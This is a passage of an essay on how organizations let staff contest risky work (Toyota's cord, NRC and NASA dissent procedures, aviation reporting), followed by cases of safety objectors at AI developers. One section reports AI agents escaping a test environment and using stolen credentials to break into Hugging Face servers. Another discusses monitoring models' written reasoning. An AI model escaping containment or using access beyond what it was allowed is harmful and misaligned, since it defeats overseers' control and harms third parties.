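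Even good laws against retaliation usually help workers only after they have been harmed. In *When the Whistle Didn't Blow* (2014), a study of the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, the political scientist Angela Day notes that workers must suffer retaliation before they can bring a claim. Many then let the matter drop because they dislike seeing themselves as victims or expect to lose. Day opens with three workers who were trying to restart a radioactive waste pump one night in 2007. Their manager told them to do it by hand, contrary to standard procedure. They had a legal right to object but complied, and within minutes the line burst and leaked 85 gallons.

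### Real offenses and mixed motives

Suppose Ruth emailed the restart log to her private account so that nobody could delete it. The company forbids this because the log contains confidential code. When it fires her for breaking the rule, she says that the real reason was her objection, and she could be right even though she did break the rule.

Suppose the company fires anyone who reaches 100 points. Ruth gets 70 points for emailing the log and 40 more because her manager is irritated about the delay. Her total is 110, so she loses her job, although she would have kept it if she had never objected. Under the contributing factor test, she should win. If emailing the log were worth 105 points, her manager's irritation would still have added to the total, but the company should win because it would have fired her anyway. Courts have no such points, so they have to look at what happened to other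 people who sent files home. If nine out of ten got a warning, the company will struggle to show that it would have fired Ruth without her objection.

If a company ignored real offenses by objectors, an engineer who expected to be fired for poor work could report a safety concern the day before and claim that the firing was retaliation. Good records from before the report protect an honest employer against such a claim. They also make it easier to see when an employer started collecting complaints about an engineer right after the report.

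Objectors' motives are often mixed too. Beri and Baker found apparent moral motives in at least 26 of their 30 cases, but also grudges in at least ten and financial motives in eight. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing they reported. Someone who resents a manager may look harder for the manager's mistakes and judge them more harshly, but may also be the only person willing to report them. We can't tell from these cases how often complaints are mistaken, because the cases came from lists that left out failed reports.

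Day points out that managers tend to react to the person who raises a concern instead of examining the technical problem. They compare the person with earlier complainers and guess at motives. They also discount warnings of a catastrophe because they can't remember one happening. The company can check Ruth's warning, whatever her motives, by restarting the pump another 400 times.

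## Rules and routines that let staff stop or contest work

Nobody at the pump company will rerun Ruth's test unless her manager agrees. Some organizations leave less to the manager by letting staff stop a job themselves, make a senior official answer a written objection, or report a mistake without penalty. Some also train people to question each other. Researchers know more about whether such arrangements get people to speak up than about whether they prevent harm.

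### Stopping the line

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who finds a loose bolt, or falls behind, pulls a cord alongside the line. This lights a lamp on a board (an "andon", after a Japanese lantern) and plays a tune. The team leader comes over while the car keeps moving. If the leader and worker fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station, the leader cancels the call and the line keeps moving. Otherwise, that part of the line stops until they have fixed it.

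The first pull of the cord is only a call for help. In a 1992 Harvard case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that typically one of these pulls stopped the line. A worker is unlikely to get a reputation as a troublemaker for something everyone does so often. In return, Toyota has to accept some lost production and keep team leaders available to answer. A factory that installed the cord without enough available leaders would soon have long stoppages or unanswered calls.

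Mishina's figures are good evidence that workers use the cord for ordinary faults, but not that it prevents injuries. The cord also can't catch a fault that looks normal on the line. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal could stick, but a worker who fitted those parts correctly had no reason to pull the cord.

In hazardous industries, the equivalent is stop-work authority. Sallman and Engler (2022), in *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives*, define it as workers' right to stop unsafe work until someone has thoroughly investigated the possible hazard and dealt with it. Their guide for the United Steelworkers union grew out of a process that the union and managers developed at Shell's refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade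 association, tells workers much the same in *Stop Work Authority*.

The right to stop work reverses the burden of proof that defeated Thiokol's engineers. A worker can stop on suspicion alone, and whoever wants to continue has to show that the work is safe. *Sounding off to stop the hurt* (Routh, 2016) describes a superintendent in West Texas, Anthony Gonzales, whose crew smelled gas as they were about to weld. Alarms confirmed a leak three or four feet away. The plant's staff put a wet blanket over it and said it was safe, but Gonzales refused to let his crew work.

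Many workers in his position would apparently have carried on. The oil engineers' magazine JPT says many front-line employees are too reluctant to stop a job when they face real danger. A trainer quoted by the human resources association SHRM says people hold back because they are new, intimidated or pressured by colleagues who have always done the job that way. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for using their authority to stop work. Apart from that survey, these are practitioners' impressions, and none of this evidence shows how many accidents the authority has prevented.

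The three Hanford workers who broke a waste line in 2007 had a right to object and didn't use it. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig also had stop-work authority in April 2010, when a pressure test on their well gave readings that should have alarmed them. Such authority only helps if workers recognize the danger, and the crew decided the readings had a harmless cause and kept working. The well blew out that night, killing 11 people.

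It would also help Ruth less than Gonzales. Someone can find and close a gas leak in hours, so the stop is short. Ruth doesn't know what is wrong with the pump, and a stop would delay the company by two weeks. Few companies would let any engineer impose that delay without review, so they need a way to decide who is right.

### Objecting on paper

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has had a procedure for deciding technical disputes among its own staff for more than 40 years. An engineer working on a draft document can file a "non-concurrence" before the agency settles its position. Afterwards, any employee can file a "differing professional opinion". Under the rules issued by NRC (2023), it goes through these steps:

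1. The engineer normally talks to managers first, then files a form explaining what is wrong with the agency's position and what could happen if it doesn't change.
2. A program manager screens the form within ten business days and may spend another ten trying to settle the dispute informally.
3. A panel of normally three people takes the case. One should come from a list the engineer suggests, and the chair can't be the engineer's boss or that boss's own boss.
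4. The panel writes a summary of the issues and asks the engineer to agree to it, which makes it harder to answer a milder objection than the one the engineer raised.
5. The panel investigates and sends its report to a senior manager, who doesn't have to follow it.
6. The senior manager decides and gives the engineer the reasons.
7. The engineer can appeal to the executive director for operations, who runs the agency's staff.

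The panel should ignore the engineer's qualifications and possible motives. This addresses the habit Day described of managers reacting to the person instead of the problem.

NRC aims to decide a case within 135 business days and any appeal within another 77, or about ten months in total. According to *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of dissent procedures at six federal agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, when the target was 120. Ruth is nine days from a release, so she would have to use the non-concurrence route instead.

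Few people use the procedure. Each year from 2010 to 2018, staff filed an average of almost 15 non-concurrences and a little over three differing professional opinions, or about one opinion for every thousand employees. The counts alone don't show whether the numbers are low because informal talks settle most disputes, as some former officials told the Project On Government Oversight about such channels, or because people are afraid to file.

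Surveys suggest that fear is part of the explanation. NRC (2014) reported that 15% of employees were unwilling to use the procedure, 18% worried that using it could affect their careers and another 46% were unsure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that in 2015 only 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020) surveyed 2,132 employees and found that senior managers rated the dissent procedures far more favorably than the agency as a whole did, while non-supervisory employees rated them significantly less favorably. The people who decide these cases may therefore misjudge how safe employees feel bringing them.

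People who had filed gave conflicting accounts. The NRC surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there in 2014, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, eight said they had received fair treatment, and six had won awards. But this survey left out anyone who had quit or lost their job. In a 2013 survey of people who had filed non-concurrences, 75% of respondents said they had received a worse performance rating as a result. In 2016, every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned in an article that "every respondent" could have been one person, although more than one filer had privately told the writer that they had answered that way.

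Individual cases also vary. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who filed three opinions, wrote that managers then kept him out of working groups on subjects in which he was the agency's expert. In 2019, an employee who objected to a position on reactor fuel lost at first, then appealed. The agency clarified its policies, and its operations chief praised the employee's "critical thinking". Such cases show that the procedure can change decisions, but accidents at American reactors are too rare to measure whether it has prevented any.

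The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) procedure for staff objections takes up experts' time. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, report the views of former NRC commissioners, managers and staff. Their organization, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wants faster licensing of new reactors. Participants valued the procedure, and one said, "I shudder to think" what would happen without it. But they also said that cases could drag on, sometimes for years, and that some filers only wanted the agency to record their view. Lutz and Cole recommend settling minor cases early and matching the effort to the issue's safety significance.

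That would save time on trivial disputes, but the dispute may be about how dangerous something is. If Ruth's manager could class three bad restarts as minor before anyone investigated them, his choice of procedure would decide the case. On March 6, 2026, the NRC introduced a revision to its Differing Views Program meant to significantly reduce the time each case takes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

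### NASA's second chain of command

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA needed more than a way for staff to complain. Shuttle managers were responsible for the schedule and budget, and they could also waive technical requirements. The board recommended giving control of the requirements and all waivers to an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

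NASA eventually created technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. These people work on a project but answer to a separate chain of command, which NASA funds outside the project's budget. A project manager who wants to depart from a technical requirement needs their agreement. If they refuse, the dispute goes up both chains, if necessary to the head of NASA. The arrangement requires extra senior engineers and sometimes takes more time. It also depends on the reviewers knowing the project well without becoming so close to it that they stop objecting.

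An early test came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching because more foam could come off the fuel tank. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, heard their objections but overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Neither man appealed, for the same reason. Unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, Griffin knew who objected and why. The shuttle flew safely, though that doesn't prove he was right about the foam. Scolese became NASA's acting administrator in 2009.

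Employees without such a post can use NASA's dissent process, which *Stifling Dissent* also describes. The two sides write one document for the responsible manager, with the facts they agree on, their own positions and their reasons. A dissenter who loses can appeal all the way to the head of NASA. NASA usually puts the decision on hold meanwhile, and managers may go ahead only if they acknowledge and accept responsibility for the risk.

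Two cases that a NASA safety manager helped with took between four and seven months. The story of Scolese and O'Connor is evidence that an objection can reach the top intact, but nobody knows how often employees use the process or how often they win, because NASA keeps no central record.

### Reporting a mistake without a penalty

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's pilots.

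The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was partly a response to that crash. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, sends a report to NASA rather than to the FAA, which could punish the pilot. NASA's staff may call with questions. They then remove the names, return the part of the form that identifies the pilot, and send out alerts about hazards.

In exchange, the pilot gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it but won't fine the pilot or suspend the license, provided that:

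- the pilot reported it within ten days;
- it wasn't deliberate;
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal that the pilot was unfit to fly;
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the past five years.

This can make C, the cost of speaking in Ruth's inequality, negative, because a pilot who stays silent gives up protection. Pilots and others have filed well over a million reports, which is strong evidence that people will report when it is safe and useful to them. It is weaker evidence that reporting reduced crashes, because although flying became much safer, the FAA also responded to the TWA crash by requiring airliners to carry devices that warn of approaching ground. The number of reports also doesn't show how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary.

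The immunity also does little for an objector. It protects people from a regulator's penalty for their own mistakes, but Ruth hasn't made a mistake and needs protection from her manager. NASA's internal safety reporting system, set up after Challenger, comes closer to providing that. Employees and contractors mail their concerns to an outside firm, which removes identifying details before NASA's safety officials see them. People used it at least 808 times in 33 years, or almost 25 times a year. Anonymity would protect Ruth less well, because everyone would recognize her as the person who had restarted the pump 400 times.

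Software companies have borrowed the idea of separating learning from punishment, and many hold a blameless review after a failure. The people involved write down what happened minute by minute, what each of them knew at the time, and what made the failure possible. They assume everyone acted reasonably given what they knew, and assign each repair to a named person with a due date. An engineer who typed the wrong command can then say so, and the team can ask why one command could do so much damage.

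These reviews take hours of engineers' time, which is wasted if nobody makes the repairs. They also start only after something has gone wrong. If a director overrode a warning, a review that politely avoids blame may leave out the most important fact. DORA's surveys associate low-blame cultures with better security practices, but can't establish that the reviews caused those practices.

Teams that use an error budget, a method popularized by Google's reliability engineers, agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If a service should work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Developers can release what they like until those minutes are used up. Then they stop releasing new features and work on reliability.

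If a team agrees on a release limit before anyone has a launch to defend, no one person has to block the release. Suppose Ruth's company had agreed in January not to ship a pump that runs at the wrong rate after more than one restart in 1,000. A pump that just met this limit would fail three or more times in 400 restarts less than 1% of the time. The three failures in Ruth's log would therefore be enough to stop the release, and colleagues who objected would have to argue against a limit they had accepted months before.

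Error budgets suit small, frequent failures that a company can count. They work badly for rare disasters, because a hospital can't allow a set number of patients to be poisoned each year, and the first sign of trouble may be a death. Executives can also raise the limit when it becomes inconvenient. The existence of an error budget is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a record of the launches it has delayed.

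### Teaching crews to speak and captains to listen

In December 1978, a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while he dealt with a landing gear problem. His crew mentioned that fuel was running low, but nobody told him plainly to land. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators recommended training captains to make use of their crews and training other crew members to be more assertive.

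Airlines train crews in crew resource management, which teaches them to share information, divide up work and challenge each other. Crews practice emergencies in a simulator and then discuss what they said. In a common script, the speaker gets the captain's attention, states the concern, suggests an action and asks for agreement: "Captain, I'm worried about fuel. We have 15 minutes left. I think we should land now. Do you agree?" The last question makes it hard for the captain to reply with a vague "okay". Captains also practice asking for such warnings and answering them, so junior crew members aren't solely responsible for getting concerns heard.

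In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training. People generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved more as their instructors wanted, but the reviewers could not tell whether it made flying safer. Fatal accidents are so rare that one airline's clean record would prove very little either way. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and averages one fatal accident per million flights, and training halves that rate. Its chance of going four years without a fatal accident would be about 14% without the training and 37% with it.

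Every crew member has to repeat the training and loses working days to it. It may also transfer poorly to an office. Pilots share a cockpit and a clear goal, and usually face the same danger, while Ruth's manager can disagree with her for weeks without being at risk.

### Pretending to disagree

An easier option is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist, has compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Participants discussed how much compensation someone should receive, and each learned that two others shared her preference for a low amount. In some groups, another person argued for a high amount. Participants believed either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for it. The researchers had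 written the arguments in advance, so the wording was identical in both cases.

When participants listed their thoughts, the devil's advocate seemed mostly to have prompted ones that supported what they already believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, next looked at the solutions that groups produced. They tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned argument, one whose real opinion contradicted it and one whose real opinion was unknown. A person who truly disagreed stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three.

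An appointed devil's advocate may be less useful than a sincere opponent. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests this is partly because you can't really argue with someone who is pretending, while a sincere opponent might be persuaded or might persuade you. People may also feel they have done their duty by listening to the official critic.

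Role-play still has some uses. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* studied 25 groups and compared the use of a devil's advocate with dialectical inquiry, another staged method in which people debate a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. All of these experiments measured thoughts, plans or solutions, so we can only infer whether real dissent prevents more accidents than staged dissent.

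Omar falls between the two, because the company pays him to look for objections but he believes the ones he raises. The risk managers who reduced mortgage defaults in Berg's study were in a similar position. They could also refuse a loan, a power no devil's advocate in Nemeth's experiments had. A company that has someone like Ruth should let her make the case herself instead of asking a colleague to play her part.

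### What the better arrangements share

Five conditions recur in the procedures that give an objector a real chance. The table compares three of them.

| Condition | Toyota's cord | NRC's differing professional opinion | NASA's dissent process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | The team leader | A program manager, then a senior manager | The manager responsible for the decision |
| Deadline for a reply | Before the car leaves the station | A goal of 135 business days | None |
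| Recorded reasons | Unnecessary for most pulls | Yes | Yes, from both sides |
| Appeal | Unnecessary, since the line stops | To the head of operations | Up to the head of NASA |
| Objectors who visibly did well | Everyone pulls it | Some filers received awards | One directorate gives dissenters a cash prize |

Nobody has tested these conditions one at a time, so the case for each is based on the failures it would prevent. A named recipient can't assume that somebody else is dealing with the warning. A deadline keeps a manager from putting off an answer until the pump ships. Requiring written reasons makes it harder for the manager to reject an objection without understanding it, and lets others check the reasons later.

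An appeal matters most when the first decision-maker has something to lose. At the NRC, appeals normally go to the head of operations, who is at the top of the engineer's own chain of command. Employees can also go to the inspector general, but a 2018 NRC study acknowledged that he might refer a retaliation complaint back to the managers it concerned.

Visible examples may be the hardest condition to meet, because staff compare the awards with what they hear from colleagues. Troy Pruett, a senior NRC manager who filed an opinion himself, wrote in 2017 that executives had called such filings "nuclear bombs". Jonathan Finer, a former chief of staff to the secretary of state, told the Project On Government Oversight that only promotions and appointments change a culture in which people are reluctant to dissent. An award may help, but colleagues will notice if objectors are still in the same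 jobs ten years later.

### Dissent that changes nothing

A formal channel can also make objections easier to ignore. The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, partly because of leaks. A top official, William Macomber, called the right to dissent very important but added, "we want to keep it in the house." Diplomats can write to the secretary of state's policy planning staff and usually get an answer within 60 days, but many answers only restate the existing policy. Joseph Cassidy used the channel to criticize American strategy in Iraq. Long afterwards, he heard informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks."

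This process guarantees a reply by a deadline, but the listening is token. Once objectors have used the proper route and received a reply, complaining further looks unreasonable, and managers can point to the channel as proof that they welcome dissent. The channel may also keep a warning from people who would have acted on it. Thomas Boyatt, who had objected to American policy before the 1974 invasion of Cyprus, kept his dissent inside the department and later wrote that the decision had haunted him.

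NRC's procedure is open to a milder version of the same criticism. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* points out that a filer can nominate only one member of a panel of at least three, so the filer's sympathizers will never have a majority. A panel full of sympathizers would arguably be no fairer. The more serious weakness is that the senior manager can overrule the panel even when it agrees with the filer.

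What happens to the work while an objection is pending is better evidence of whether a channel lets staff object without changing anything than the proportion of objections managers reject. The rejection rate is not conclusive, because many sincere objections are wrong. The State Department can carry on with a policy while it drafts a polite reply. At NASA, the work usually has to wait, or a manager has to accept responsibility for the risk, so ignoring an objection has consequences.

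Even a rejected objection can be useful if it is in writing, because outsiders can ask to read it, which they can't do with doubts that engineers mention only in meetings. In September 2026, two senior members of Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, wrote to the NRC about the wholesale revision of its rules, which includes plans to loosen requirements on radiation exposure. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion that staff had filed about the changes, along with management's replies.

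## What happened to people who objected inside AI developers

Members of Congress could ask the NRC for its staff's objections because the agency keeps them in writing. Outsiders know far less about objections at AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models. Most of the public record comes from disputes that ended in a resignation, a dismissal or an open letter, usually because the person who left decided to talk. The companies tend to answer in a sentence or two, so the record covers people's objections fairly well but explains little about why some of them lost their jobs.

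### A research paper at Google

In late 2020 managers at Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team there on the ethics of AI, to withdraw a paper or take the Google authors' names off it. The paper, which she had written with colleagues and outside academics, was about the dangers of ever-larger language models, the kind of AI that chatbots now run on. It warned that these models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudices from the internet and could produce fluent text that misled people. Gebru replied that she would remove her own name if Google met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed the paper, and that otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticizing the company's diversity efforts.

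On December 2, Google cited the email and told Gebru that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's standard for publication. Neither side disputes that she set conditions or that Google ended her employment before she had chosen a date. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, and the chief executive apologized for the doubts her departure had caused among staff.

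In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had searched her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents out of the company. As with the restart log that Ruth emailed to herself, the employer cited a real rule that the employee would have had no reason to break without the earlier dispute.

### OpenAI in 2024

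In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaks, according to The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had written a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and sent it to members of the board. By his account, OpenAI first gave him a warning over the memo, and when it later fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

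The leak OpenAI cited was a document he had shared with three outside researchers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) recalls that he called it a benign brainstorming document. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure. Both sides agree that he shared the document and that he took his concerns to the board. If he reported the conversation accurately, the memo determined which of two penalties he received, which is the kind of effect the contributing factor test is meant to detect. But that test only helps people whose disclosures are protected by law.

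Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike then joined Anthropic, a rival developer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had resigned a few weeks earlier because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as its systems became more capable. He later estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Fortune, 2024). Some of them may have left for reasons unrelated to safety.

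Kokotajlo also refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which barred departing employees from ever criticizing the company. Those who did not sign risked losing shares they had already earned. He said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Terms like these make speaking out financially riskier for people whom the company can no longer fire or pass over for a raise. If a departing engineer holds shares worth $2 million and thinks that speaking out carries a 10% chance of losing them, one critical interview would cost her an expected $200,000.

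After the news outlet Vox reported on the terms in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. According to CapEdge, he announced in August that the company had removed the ban on criticism and the provisions for canceling shares. No one disputes what the documents said. The objectors won, but they needed a journalist and the threat of bad publicity.

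In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive (Press Herald, 2024). The same article describes an earlier dispute over GPT-4 Omni, which OpenAI released in May. Employees had worried about the schedule, and the company reportedly sped through the safety tests to meet its release date. A spokesperson said, "We didn't cut corners on our safety process," but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Both accounts could be true, because a team can finish every planned test and still have no time to think about the results.

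Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on June 4, 2024. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them broke no law. They asked companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization;
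- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

In a 2024 letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, described a 2022 test in India in which Microsoft's search engine used GPT-4 before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft denied this at first, but changed its answer after a former OpenAI employee reported the test.

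### Six resignations and disputes, late 2025 to September 2026

At least two OpenAI employees reportedly quit because the company had become more guarded about releasing economic research that made AI look bad, such as data on the jobs it might replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* names one of them as Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

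In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male coworker because of his sex, and she called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO, which credits The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI also said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

This dispute is harder for outsiders to judge than one about a leak, where someone can at least compare a document with a written policy. A discrimination complaint may depend on what two people said to each other, and the company has good reason to protect the coworker's privacy. She opposed the product, but the complaint could still be true, and some executives could also have been glad of a reason to remove her. The accusation can hurt her chances of getting another job whether or not it is true.

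The next month a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI resigned over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could be used to manipulate people. She explained her "deep reservations" in an essay for The New York Times. Like Leike, she objected publicly as she left, when she had less to lose than someone who meant to stay.

Devin Kim sued xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in June. Unlike an essay or a post, a lawsuit can lead a court to order a company to hand over its emails, but a complaint by itself is only the plaintiff's account.

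Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly warned that the leading AI developers, including OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gaming with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). He left by his own choice, so his case is not evidence of retaliation.

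Coxon's resignation got the attention of lawmakers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and many people, including some executives, called for slowing AI development or averting disaster in other ways. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Coxon, because people were already alarmed by an incident that had also contributed to his decision to leave.

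### A warning before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. Without being told to, the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their assigned task.

Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account appears in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), which takes it from a letter by members of Congress, who cite The New York Times.

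If the account is right, the executives understood the warning and rejected it, which Pandolfo and colleagues would count as engaging with it. But the executives cited the schedule, which left open whether the employees were right about the danger. Ruth's manager would be doing the same if he responded to her three bad restarts by citing the schedule.

In late October OpenAI said it had replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that better monitoring could have helped, as the two employees had argued. It doesn't prove that monitors built in the spring would have worked, since by October the engineers knew what to look for.

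### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI investigated the breach and let researchers from two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR's report came out in late August. Within weeks, OpenAI had fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who helped lead its work on "safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

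All three cared about whether people can monitor what AI models are doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs of trouble. Korbak and Balesni both studied this kind of monitoring at OpenAI, and Balesni was also trying to get rival companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that Astra, a new OpenAI model, used a technique that made such monitoring harder.

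OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. According to Free Press Journal's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Some of their chats with him reportedly used a setting that deletes messages after a while.

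News of the dismissals broke on October 1. OpenAI said its investigation had "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it they deny being the source for the article and point out that the article hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention rumors about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

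Each of the three has described the reason OpenAI gave. The table combines the letter with their posts on X, as reported by NPR and Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

| Person | Reason they say they heard | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
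| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details from what he shared, kept his managers informed and never gave away company secrets |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it; she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes |

Korbak said that he got the reason only verbally and without details, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

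OpenAI denied punishing them for their views. Its statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and referred to "a thorough investigation" and "clear policies". OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once. It has not said publicly what they shared.

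The two sides agree that the three worked on safety, that they talked to outsiders, and that OpenAI fired them after an investigation into how they handled information. Wang also agrees that she opened an email meant for someone else. The sides disagree about whether anyone passed on confidential information, whether the rules were clear at the time, and whether OpenAI would have fired people with different views for doing the same things.

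### What would decide between the two accounts

Some facts favor OpenAI. It had known for some time that these employees were critics, yet it had trusted two of them with its most embarrassing investigation and had not fired any of them for their blunt public remarks. The leak inquiry followed a published article about a design that did exist. The company also had other reasons to worry, since an OpenAI engineer had recently been arrested on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

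Other facts favor the three. Outside contact was part of Korbak's and Balesni's work, and Greenblatt belonged to one of the two groups that OpenAI had allowed to see its records. So talking to him was not obviously wrong, and whether it was wrong depends on what they told him. Disappearing messages may leave OpenAI unable to prove a leak and the three unable to disprove one.

OpenAI has also described the offense in different ways. On October 1, it said the violations included work with an outside organization that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times. About a week later, it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond such work, while Forlini reported that OpenAI did not link the firings to communication with METR. These statements are consistent if METR was one part of a larger case, but Korbak and Balesni both say contact with outsiders was the only reason they were given.

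Where investigators look also affects whom they catch. Suppose 200 people at a company know about a secret design, and 20% of them have broken some rule about handling information. Investigators who checked everyone would find 40 offenders. If they checked only the 15 people who regularly talk to outside safety groups, they would find about three, all of them safety staff. Those three would have broken real rules, even though safety staff were no more careless than anyone else. It is sensible to start a leak inquiry with people who talk to outsiders, but to judge whether safety staff were singled out, one also needs to know whether investigators checked anyone else and what happened to colleagues who did similar things.

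OpenAI could answer much of this by giving an independent reviewer the policies in force that summer, the evidence against each person, and its past penalties for similar offenses. It might reasonably refuse to publish these records, since they could contain the secrets it was trying to protect, but a reviewer bound to confidentiality could still say whether the penalties were consistent.

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked for some of this on October 29. According to Constantin, they sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions to answer by November 13. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

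### The effect on those who stayed

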